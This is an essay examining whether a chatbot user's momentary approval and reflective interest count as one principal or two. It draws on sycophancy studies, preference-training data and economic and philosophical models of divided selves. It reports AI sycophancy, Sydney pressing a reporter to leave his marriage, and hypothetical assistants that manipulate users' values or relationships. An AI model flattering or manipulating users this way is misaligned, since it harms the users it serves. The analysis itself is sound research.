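# Momentary Approval and Reflective Interest: Is a Chatbot's User One Principal or Two?

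## What it means to ask whether one user is two principals

Many people now take personal questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, including questions about whether they have behaved well. Companies train these systems partly on people's judgements of their replies, and a reply that takes the user's side can win a good rating from someone who later regrets receiving it. We could say that the chatbot misread what its user wanted, or that it read her correctly but served one of two parties, the user as she is now, at the expense of the other, the user as she will be once she has thought it over.

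Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister. While still angry, she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks it to confirm that she doesn't need to apologise. It does, and she is relieved and gives the reply a thumbs-up. A week later the sisters are still not speaking, and she wishes the chatbot had questioned her.

A principal is a person or organization that an assistant acts for and whose wishes or interests it should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its chatbot Claude should behave, lists three types of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users. The sister is not a principal because Claude does not act for her, though it should care about her interests.

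A user appears only once on Anthropic's list of principals, regardless of time, but one person can already fill two places on it. A developer who builds an app on Claude and then chats with it is both operator and user, because the roles depend on a person's position in the conversation. Operators typically write the standing instructions, and users type the messages. So one person can be two principals without paradox, but dividing a user by time or state of mind would be a new step.

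Her relief and her thumbs-up are momentary approval, meaning what a user likes, chooses or rates highly during a conversation or just after it. Her reflective interest is what she would endorse when calm, informed and able to consider the consequences. A reversal occurs when she judges the same reply differently on later reflection than she did in the moment. What she thinks a week later is evidence of her reflective interest, though the two can differ. By then she may be calmer and know more, or her mother may have just reproached her over the phone.

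### Comfort without endorsement

Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. At midnight, the chatbot could validate her in two quite different ways. It might say that anyone would be upset after such an evening, or that she owes her sister nothing. In *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots that serve long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish empathic support from endorsement, which means judging that the user's account is true or her conduct right. They argue that training on approval teaches models to conflate the two.

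A chatbot can reply warmly without endorsing anything. It could sympathise, point out that it has heard only one side, and suggest that the apology can wait until morning. Researchers can also vary endorsement while keeping the chatbot's manner the same. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), every version of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how it responded to participants' views. Warmth and endorsement are harder to separate in training. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that models trained to be warm and empathetic become substantially more sycophantic.

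The distinction affects how many principals we count. If she wanted only comfort at midnight, a warm reply that left the question of the apology open would have pleased her both then and a week later, and there would be no need to posit a second principal. The case is harder if she wanted the verdict.

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that a chatbot gives because it pleases the user, whether or not it is warranted. On this definition, the midnight reply could be sycophantic even if she owed no apology. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Alignment Without Understanding*: a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate, because its defining feature is that it is oriented towards pleasing the user. Other researchers reserve the word for unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only "inappropriate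 agreement", where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Researchers can't inspect a chatbot's motives directly, so they look for patterns in its output. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) uses a test from an existing benchmark that gives a model two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and counts how often the model finds neither narrator at fault. If a chatbot tells a user that they need not apologise to their sister, but would also have told the sister that she need not apologise, it is siding with whoever asks.

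Even specialists disagree about what separates sympathy from sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtler behaviours towards the person, such as leaving out feedback that might hurt, together averaged only 0.14. A midnight reply that comforted the woman and never mentioned her sister's side would be one of these disputed cases.

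### What a rating records

Developers commonly turn human judgements into training in three steps. Raters first compare replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers then fit a preference model, a second model that gives every reply a score, so that the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

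1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Last, the developers adjust the chatbot itself so that it produces replies with high scores. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula does not include when a choice was made. Each score represents a choice that someone made soon after reading, and ordinarily no one asks them again a week later. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such labels are cheap to collect, while regret comes later, is hard to observe and is hard to trace to any one reply. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, it may be reasonable to answer that the other person is probably just busy. But weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and no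 single rating captures that harm.

In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a prominent example. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable replies varied across three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena holds votes by real users of an open website, and Community Alignment holds choices by annotators in five countries. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

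The average does not show how the margin varied in the cases most like the quarrel, where the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid. In those cases it rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So real users voting on an open site favoured the agreeable reply most, while annotators in a study of diverse values slightly disfavoured it. The collections also differ in their examples and instructions, so the choosers' distance from the quarrel may not explain the difference. Still, "what people prefer" depends on who is choosing and in what role, and a chatbot trained on a stranger's choices may match neither the woman's preferences at midnight nor her preferences a week later.

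Users can also approve less, in the moment, of a more accurate chatbot. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its comments on their emails. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness under repeated pushback, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, and the quality of their finished emails did not differ detectably. Naveed and Fain collected these ratings right after the task, so they did not establish that participants would change their minds on reflection. Some might still have preferred the agreeable assistant after a month's thought.

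### Four explanations of the week-later regret

The woman may have been wrong at midnight about what would happen. Suppose she wanted to stay close to her sister, as she still does, and expected a few days of silence to bring her sister round. Her regret then comes from a mistaken forecast, a reversal caused by wrong beliefs about consequences rather than by a change in values. She may also have been wrong about herself, if she was too angry to imagine how little the quarrel would matter to her by the weekend. In both cases she is one principal, and the chatbot failed her by the standards she held at midnight.

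OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a case of this sort. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage, from the October 2026 version, about an angry email that the sender might regret on reflection. The model can raise what the sender has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

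More information would not help if her problem were present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate and so drop earlier plans when the moment comes. For example, she might have told a friend a month earlier that she wants people to challenge her when she is angry. At midnight she remembers this and expects to regret an easy answer, but asks for one anyway because she wants to sleep. Whether she is then more than one principal is open to dispute. Some economists and philosophers model such a person as several selves with their own preferences, while others see one person failing to act on her settled judgement. The agreement between her earlier and later judgements is a weak reason on its own to dismiss the midnight one as a lapse, since the distress she wanted to escape was real while it lasted.

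The case for two principals is strongest when the user's values change. Perhaps at midnight she cared more about self-respect than about peace in the family and understood the consequences, but then her father fell ill and her priorities reversed. Neither judgment rests on a mistake, so the woman who gave the instruction can be seen as a different principal from the one who lives with the result.

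If the woman's later judgment decides, the answer depends on when she makes it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) acknowledges this about its formal version of the rule, a measure written D_refl(τ; θ_T), where τ is the course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at a chosen time T. The measure is high when she would, at T, prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and low when she stands by it. The woman rejects the midnight reply after a week, but she might be glad of it after a year in which her sister has treated her badly again. The rule has a further problem if the chatbot's replies helped to change her values, because her later satisfaction would then be partly the chatbot's doing.

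The conflict may also be only apparent. Her regret on the seventh day might only be guilt after her mother's call. If she thought it over calmly with all the facts, she might conclude that her sister had been cruel and that hearing so at midnight did her good. Her momentary approval and her reflective interest would then coincide, and the chatbot would have served its one principal well. Anthropic applies a similar test to reliance on Claude, which it accepts in forms that a person "would endorse on reflection", and some validation passes that test too.

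One regretful remark fits any of these explanations. We could better tell them apart if we knew what she wanted before the quarrel, and what she would have wanted at midnight if someone had told her how the week would go.

| Explanation | Before the quarrel | At midnight, knowing how the week would go | Later, calm and informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast | Either | Questioning | Questioning |
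| Present bias | Questioning | Confirmation | Questioning |
| Changed values | Confirmation | Confirmation | Questioning |
| No real conflict | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation |

Real cases will be less clear. Anger can distort a user's forecast and strengthen her wish for relief at the same time, and the chatbot may have only her message to go on.

### What depends on the number

If the user is one principal, the chatbot's task is to find out what she wants. It can use what she has written, what she has told it before, and her answers to questions, such as whether she wants comfort or a second opinion. Similarly, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to understand people's intentions and values beyond their specific instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what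 a user "really" wants. These are problems of evidence, and later evidence can correct a wrong guess. If she reports that one word about her sister's feelings would have changed her mind, the developers have learned something about how to read such requests.

With two principals, the chatbot could know exactly what she wants at midnight and what she will want in a week, and still have to choose between them. It would need some way of weighing a night's relief against a longer estrangement. Only the woman at midnight is there to consent, and it is unclear whether she can accept a risk on behalf of the woman who will bear it. It is also unclear whether an earlier self can bind a later one through an advance instruction, a standing request about how the chatbot should treat the same user later. Questioning her against her wishes would no longer be purely paternalistic, because it would partly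 protect someone else.

The question also bears on fairness. The woman can rate the reply at midnight, but usually can't a week later. If she is one principal throughout, developers are missing data that a follow-up survey could help to collect. If she is two, developers have been giving only one of them a say in how the chatbot treats both.

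## Economic and philosophical models of a person in conflict with themselves

Economists first modelled one person as several to explain why people abandon plans that they made freely and could still carry out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over several years. She picks the division she likes best today and may reconsider it at any time. Strotz concluded that she generally would not keep to the plan, even if her circumstances and desires turned out exactly as she expected.

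Strotz traced the conflict between a person's earlier plans and later choices to a particular kind of discounting. For example, he might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, in which case the date matters as much to him in January as in August. Or he might care less about it in January because it is far off, and care more as it approaches. He proved that someone who discounts for distance will confirm her earlier plans only if each further year of delay cuts the weight of a pleasure by the same proportion. She then gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1956 as she does in 1957. Strotz called this the harmony case. He supposed that most people start life overvaluing whatever is close, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently, though they sometimes lapse.

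### The discounting formula and a worked example

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, expressed this tendency in what he called a quasi-hyperbolic formula:

U(t) = u(t) + β[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

Here u(t) is what the person gets out of period t, and U(t) is the value she places in that period on the present and future together. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces value by the same proportion for each further period. Present bias is represented by β, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a single extra cut to the value of everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, there is no extra cut, and the model reduces to Strotz's harmony case.

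Take the woman who quarrelled with her sister, and squeeze the consequences into one day. Validation gives her +4 on the night and −6 the day after, while candour gives her 0 throughout. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that the present has a weight of 1, everything later has a weight of 0.5, and there is no other discounting. The day before, both effects of validation lie in the future, so it is worth

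0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1,

and she would rather have candour. At midnight the relief is immediate and only the cost is still to come:

4 + 0.5 × (−6) = +1.

Now she prefers validation, although she has learned nothing new and the payoffs are the same. Her preference changed because she now gives twice as much weight to the relief, but not to the drawback.

A woman with no present bias could make the same choice. Suppose she gives tomorrow its full weight but wrongly expects a cost of only 2. She then values validation at 4 − 2 = +2 and asks for it. She may have planned for candour the day before, when she was calm, estimated the cost correctly and valued validation at 4 − 6 = −2. Anger then made her underestimate the cost. Both women plan for candour and then ask for validation, but only the one with the bad forecast would switch if she learned the true cost at midnight.

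### Several selves in one person

Laibson described it as standard practice to treat a present-biased consumer as a sequence of "temporal selves" who play a game with one another, each in control for one period. An earlier self can make a plan but can't directly control the later selves who have to carry it out.

Strotz described two ways she could cope. One is to precommit, by removing an option in advance or attaching a penalty to it. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to rule out every plan she knows she won't follow and choose the best of the rest. In the example, "open the chatbot and accept its criticism" is worth 0 the day before, but she has to rule it out because at midnight she will ask for validation. Going to bed early with the quarrel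 still on her mind might be worth only −0.5, but if she would actually do it, it is better than the −1 she can otherwise expect.

Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The eldest always controls the money, and each year the eldest dies. What the family wants depends on which brother is in charge, and adding up the brothers' interests raises the usual difficulty of comparing different people's welfare. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose, has no meaning for choices over time.

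In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) was more interested in tactics. He proposed the name "egonomics" for the art of managing oneself as one would manage somebody else, for instance by putting the alarm clock across the room. As a boy, inspired by Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. At bedtime he was warm and left the blanket off. In the night he woke up cold, cursed his earlier self and resolved to put it back the next night, but at the next bedtime he was warm and left it off again.

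Schelling's warm boy had foresight, but it isn't obvious that he was the right one to obey, since he never felt the cold he imposed. Schelling suspected that a person who resolves to go running before breakfast may have forgotten how unpleasant it is. By the same reasoning, a woman who decides on a calm afternoon that she wants blunt criticism may be underestimating how much it will hurt at midnight. Schelling found it easy to side against the self who gets drunk and turns vicious, but much harder to take sides when somebody starves herself out of vanity and occasionally gives up and enjoys a good meal in good company. He meant only that coping with one's own behaviour is like coping with another person's, and he denied that he was offering a theory of what a self is.

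The planner-doer model ranks one side of the person above the other. Shefrin and Thaler (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, criticised Strotz for leaving out self-control and modelled the person as an organisation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, described its two members as a short-sighted doer and a far-sighted planner. When Thaler and Shefrin published the theory in 1981, they likened the conflict to that between a firm's owners and managers, and argued that people and firms use the same techniques to contain it. A planner can adopt a rule or make the doer feel guilty, just as owners can forbid certain decisions or change what managers earn from them.

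The analogy is close to the question about chatbots, because economists call the owners principals and the managers their agents. It makes the woman at midnight an unreliable employee, and implies that a chatbot that pleases her has taken its instructions from the wrong person. But the planner's satisfaction in the model depends only on what the doers experience over the whole lifetime, so tonight's relief counts for her as well as tomorrow's regret.

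In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie replaces the planner with successive motives that bargain with one another, without a separate faculty of will above them. No motive can bind the next, but each can treat its own choice as evidence of what later ones will do. If the woman gives in tonight, she will expect to give in next time.

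In the example, tonight's validation is worth +1 to her at midnight, while validation in a later quarrel is worth −1 to her now, because both its relief and its cost are still to come. If she thinks tonight's choice will set the pattern for one later quarrel, the total is 0. With two later quarrels it is −1, and she chooses candour. Ainslie uses true hyperbolic curves and Laibson uses an approximation, but grouping choices together has this effect in both. She needs no outside enforcement to keep the bargain as long as a lapse would damage her confidence in her own restraint. But she can easily evade it by deciding that tonight is an exception because her sister was unusually cruel.

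In a bargain, each self still asks what it should do for its own ends. Gold, in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, suggests that people can also reason as a team of their momentary selves, asking what the person should do over time and so acting as one agent. A team that weighted its members equally would add 4 to −6 and choose candour without any threat or device.

Most of these writers use the language of several selves as a convenience, but Jamison and Wegener (2009), in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, mean it literally. They propose that people deal with their future selves through the same mental processes they use for other people. They draw on brain imaging studies that had linked a small set of regions, including the temporoparietal junction above and behind the ear, both to working out what other people think and to imagining one's own future. In an imaging experiment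 that Wegener ran with Jamison and others, volunteers chose between money now and larger sums after a week, a month or a year. Activity around the temporoparietal junction declined as the delay grew, and the size of that decline correlated with how much extra money a volunteer needed before agreeing to wait.

That correlation is based on 16 people. Jamison and Wegener acknowledge that the region has other functions, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is thinking about a mind. They also report that imaging studies disagree about whether one brain system or two handle choices between now and later. Even a shared process would show less than their language suggests, because the woman may use the same ability to recognise her own face and her sister's in photographs without her own face being someone else's.

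### One agent under temptation

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) explain the same struggles with one agent whose preferences never change. She has preferences about menus as well as about the items on them. For example, in the morning she wants a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at noon, so she prefers a restaurant that doesn't serve one. A standard economic agent would never mind an extra option, since she could ignore it.

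In their model she ranks the options in two ways. One ranking, u, is how she would choose if she could commit herself in advance, and the other, v, is how tempting each option is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum is the highest score on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v. The gap between the temptation score of her choice and that of the most tempting option is her cost of self-control.

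Suppose candour scores 0 on both rankings, and validation scores −1 on u and 2 on v. If the chatbot offers both, validation totals −1 + 2 = +1 and candour totals 0, so she chooses validation, and the menu is worth 1 − 2 = −1. This single agent has the same values as Laibson's two selves, −1 in advance and +1 at midnight. If validation were less tempting, with a v of 0.5, she would choose candour and the menu would be worth 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. She would get the reply she wanted but still be worse off than with a chatbot that gives only candid replies, because she had to resist validation. Laibson's selves never have to resist, since each takes what it prefers at the time.

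Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes that, for the person choosing, a merger of two menus is never better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini object that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might accumulate, which would make a merged menu more trying than either of the original menus.

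In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Levine and Fudenberg (2006) describe a patient long-run self who makes the decisions but loses utility when she overrules an impulsive short-run self. In the simplest version, the loss is proportional to the immediate pleasure she gives up. Validation is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the long-run self. Candour is worth 0, minus the loss from refusing 4 points of relief. If she loses 0.75 for each point refused, candour is worth −3, so she chooses validation. The day before, the short-run self has no interest in the following night, so the long-run self can rule out validation without any loss. Levine and Fudenberg use the model to explain why people give in more easily when they have a lot on their minds, which may also apply to someone who is tired and upset.

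It is hard to say how many agents this model contains. The long-run self makes all the strategic choices, and economists can solve the model as one person's problem with an added cost. But in a supplement to *Timing and Self Control* (2012), a later paper using the same approach, Fudenberg and Levine derive the model from a game between a long-run self and a series of shorter-run selves. So the reader can interpret the cost as one person's effort or as the outcome of a contest between the selves.

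### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) treats someone in inner conflict as one person with two levels of desire. First-order desires include wanting a drug, while second-order desires are about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he is in a sense overpowered by a desire he has rejected. Frankfurt thought that such preferences about one's own will distinguish a person from a creature that merely acts on its strongest impulse.

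This conflict can occur in a single moment. At midnight the woman may want to hear that she was right and also wish that she didn't want to hear it. If Frankfurt is correct, the chatbot has one principal, and her wish shows which of her desires she endorses.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire in the conflict, and that being about other desires doesn't give it authority over them. The woman may wish she didn't want comfort because she is proud of being tough, and the pride may do her more harm than the comfort. If she needs a third-order desire to approve of the second, the same problem arises for the third. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires, after which no further ranking is needed. His critics asked why a decisive commitment has authority when an ordinary desire doesn't.

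Watson's own proposal separates what a person wants from what she judges worthwhile. A squash player who has just lost may badly want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, yet see nothing good in doing so. The proposal fits the idea of reflective interest better than a ranking of desires does, because it concerns what the woman has reason to value and allows for her being mistaken. But it is also harder to apply to her because, unlike the squash player, she may sincerely judge at midnight that what she wants, to be comforted, is worth something.

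### Whether behaviour can settle the count

All four numerical accounts of the woman lead to the same behaviour. The table gives the value of validation minus the value of candour, and these differences can be compared only within a row.

| Account | The day before | At midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Successive selves with present bias | −1 | +1 |
| One self who misjudges the cost when angry | −2 | +2 |
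| One self under temptation | −1 | +1 |
| A long-run self who pays for self-control | −2 | +1 |

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that a single agent under strong enough temptation can reproduce the choices of Laibson's sequence of selves in any problem with finitely many periods and options and no chance events. Laibson's selves can't reproduce all of that agent's choices, because the agent can also resist temptation at some loss of utility.

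Some people would take $10 for themselves over $8 for themselves and $4 for a stranger. Researchers could probably find a delay at which the same share of people would take $10 now over $8 now and $4 for themselves later. Jamison and Wegener concede that this match would reveal almost nothing about whether the two decisions involve the same process, so they turned to brain scans.

Demand for commitment looks more promising. Gul and Pesendorfer propose a test that is easy to adapt to chatbots. Before any quarrel, the woman would rank three chatbots: one that always validates, one that is always candid, and one that lets her choose between the two at the time. If she strictly prefers the candid one to the one that lets her choose, validation is a temptation for her, because she expects that just having it available would leave her worse off.

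Her preference for excluding validation would rule out the standard agent, who never minds an extra option, but we could not infer from it how many selves she has. A present-biased woman who foresees what she will choose at midnight would give up as much as 1 point the day before to exclude validation. A woman who knows that anger distorts her forecasts would give up as much as 2, even though she has no present bias. A woman who is only slightly tempted by validation would give up 0.5 to avoid a struggle she expects to win.

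A lack of demand for commitment does not show that the woman is undivided either. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) distinguishes sophisticated people, who foresee their present bias, from naive people, who believe they will do tomorrow what they plan today and so see no reason to bind themselves. Laibson reports that some participants in experiments accept limits on their future choices but rarely pay for them. Outside experiments he found few pure examples of commitment, among them software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Strotz had already suggested why even people who know themselves well might not bind themselves. The future is uncertain, and people pay to keep options open as well as to close them. The woman, for example, may one day be blameless in a quarrel and need to hear it.

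Even when people limit themselves, researchers can disagree about why. Shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets although larger ones cost less per portion. Gul and Pesendorfer cite this as possible evidence of a desire for commitment. Laibson points out that a naive shopper might buy the small packet because she expects to want only one portion.

These models matter most to the question of principals when they predict the same behavior but have different implications for what is good for the person. Suppose someone removes validation from the menu. In Strotz's model, this is a clear improvement only if every self gains, and the woman at midnight loses a point. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the one agent is clearly better off. But they get this result by measuring her welfare with the ranking she would use if she could commit in advance. When she gives in, the temptation scores cancel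 out of the formula, so her relief at midnight counts only as much as she valued it beforehand.

Laibson notes that economists commonly drop β when they judge welfare, which makes validation worth 4 − 6 = −2. He defends this by arguing that the person herself agrees whenever both outcomes lie in the future. Strotz reached a similar position, despite his doubts about consumer sovereignty. He would trust people to divide things between future dates as long as none was close, and would let them bind themselves if the binding began a couple of years later. Both economists give priority to the view from a distance, which Schelling's boy also had while he was warm.

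### Selves in a model and parties with claims

A model that divides a person into several selves can predict behaviour well without showing that an assistant has obligations to each self. Laibson took his formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak's work on how much each generation saves for the next, where the later parties are other people with their own claims. The same formula applies when the later party is the saver herself next month, so the formula alone can't establish that her later self has a separate claim.

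The number of selves also depends on the modeller's choice of time unit. In Laibson's game a person has one self per period, so a week has seven selves if the periods are days and 168 if they are hours. Strotz treated time as continuous, which gives infinitely many. Switching from days to hours does not give a chatbot more principals, so the number of selves in these models is not a count of its principals.

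To count the woman at midnight and the woman a week later as separate principals, we would need a reason to think that a gain to one does not make up for a loss to the other. People often accept a loss now for a gain later in their own lives, as when they study for an exam or visit the dentist. The same trade between strangers would need consent or some other justification. We can't tell from the economic models whether the midnight reply is more like a trade within one life or a trade between strangers. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating some trades within a single life more like trades between strangers.

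### Hours and decades

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's survival over time consists of psychological and physical connections, with no further fact beneath them. The psychological connections include memories, intentions that lead to later actions, and persisting beliefs, desires and traits. These connections vary in degree and weaken over a long life. The magazine Nautilus summarises this view as a chain of successive selves, each linked to its neighbours but distinct from them. Parfit gives the example of a boy who takes up smoking although he knows he may suffer for it decades later. The boy does not identify with the man he will become, and in some ways regards him like another person.

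On this view, one night weakens the connection between a person's earlier and later selves far less than forty years do. Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. The woman who wakes up after the quarrel still has almost all the memories, attachments and plans she had the night before, so a theory of fading connection gives little support for treating her as someone new.

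Suppose her connection to her future self fades by 10% a year and she cares about her future in proportion to it. Tomorrow's loss of −6 would still count as about −5.998, so the relief of +4 could not justify it. The relief would outweigh the loss only if the loss came nearly four years later. Fading at a steady rate is also Strotz's harmony case, so it could make her impatient but would never make her reverse a plan. The marketing researchers Bartels and Urminsky make the same distinction in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, where they use weak connection to the future self to explain why people are impatient in general and treat present bias as a separate question.

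Like the passage of time, a bereavement or a religious conversion can weaken these connections. Either can change someone's priorities within days, though most of her memories and habits survive. Because connection is a matter of degree, there may be no particular year in which one self gives way to another, so the question of whether a user is one principal or two over decades may not have a sharp answer.

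Parfit described a case in which it seems natural to count one person as two. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she gave her word to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it. She would have much less reason to think this if he had changed his mind the morning after signing.

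## Proposals for what an assistant should serve when its user is divided

The Russian nobleman's wife knew what her husband had wanted when he was young and what he wanted in middle age, but she still had to choose between them. A chatbot may face the same choice, or it may have the easier problem of not yet knowing what its user wants. Researchers have proposed rules for both situations, often assuming without argument that one side of the person should take priority.

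### Serving the request, the parts or the whole person

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) start by asking whether a person is aligned with herself. Their toy model divides her into parts that have different goals but share one picture of the world, and an aggregation rule turns those goals into actions. In the woman who quarrelled with her sister, one part wants relief and another wants her sister back, and at midnight the rule produces a request for validation.

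An assistant could do what the user asks, and so serve whatever decision her competing parts reach. This neglects the parts that were outvoted. It also lets a capable assistant win approval by changing the parts. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user who asks for help to be more productive at work. If he stopped caring about his friends, family, sport and art, he would probably pay more attention to work, at least for a while, and get the productivity he asked for.

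The assistant could instead serve the parts of the person, by working out what each one wants and finding a better compromise than she found herself. Their example is a user who wants a nice holiday with her partner. After simulating years of her inner dialogue, the assistant concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, so it books a horrible holiday to make them break up. It may be right about her, but she hasn't decided to leave him, and the assistant has replaced her way of deciding with its own.

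A large model might also learn the whole person: the parts, the rule and the picture of the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think something like this already happens in language models. Learning all this only postpones the choice, because someone still has to decide what the system should do with what it has learned. If the system then reasons further than the woman could, the parts that are easiest to compute may gain influence, and a wish for praise is probably easier to compute than a wish to be a good sister.

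An assistant could ask the user which of her desires she would like to prevail, but Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that this yields one answer. A person's desires and her views about those desires adjust to each other, and they may settle in many different ways. She could become someone who seeks comfort after a quarrel and thinks of it as being kind to herself, or someone who seeks criticism and is proud of it. Either outcome would be stable, and she would approve of who she was. A chatbot's first few replies might determine which she became. Kulveit and Hadshar present this as an intuition and do not prove it.

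They also discuss Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love to a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Presumably he wanted to stay with his wife. He also wanted a shocking story that his peers would remember, which Sydney gave him. Unless we say which part of him counts, we can describe almost any behaviour as aligned with him.

### What choices reveal

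Much of the technical work treats the user's calm, far-sighted side as the real person. The remaining difficulty is inferring that side's preferences from behaviour that the other side partly controls.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, extends the economists' dual-self models to long sequences of choices. Suppose a dieter's impulsive system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while her deliberate system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but it loses ψ points for every point of pleasure it denies system 1. The donut is then worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she eats the donut if ψ is above 2. When she orders today for tomorrow, the penalty for denying system 1 the donut is smaller, because system 1 discounts the future more steeply. With the discount factors from Peysakhovich's simulation,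 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she orders kale for tomorrow as long as ψ is no more than 3.3. If ψ is 3, she repeatedly plans to have kale but eats a donut when the time comes.

In the simulation, agents moved around a grid that contained one donut and one kale smoothie. Those that started close to the donut ate it, and others took a detour around it to reach the kale. Peysakhovich applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour by assuming that people pursue them consistently. The result was that the agents liked donuts, since the model had no other way to explain why any were eaten. An assistant relying on this result would hand over a donut when system 2 would rather have nothing.

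A method designed for two systems correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts, but it depended on the right assumptions about system 1. When Peysakhovich had the method assume that system 1 always expects to get its way from the next step on, although the simulated system 1 foresaw system 2's restraint, it made the same mistake as the standard method. A developer who infers the woman's goals from her thumbs-up could make that mistake too, and one who allows for her impulses could still misjudge how they work.

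Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Their platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. A user's average benefit from a visit, judged by system 2, and the average number of items she looks at are

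benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is what an item is worth to system 2 while it remains interested, and W is what the user could have got from doing something else. After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. The item hooks system 1 with probability p, and system 1 then moves on to the next item whether or not system 2 has had enough.

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.5. If nothing hooks system 1 (p = 0), she looks at 2 items on average and gains 2. If the platform raises p to 0.5, she looks at 3 items and gains only 1. At a p of two thirds she looks at 4 and gains nothing, and beyond that she stops visiting. If the platform instead leaves p at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.75, she also looks at 4 items but gains 4. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits alone which of these two changes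 it has made.

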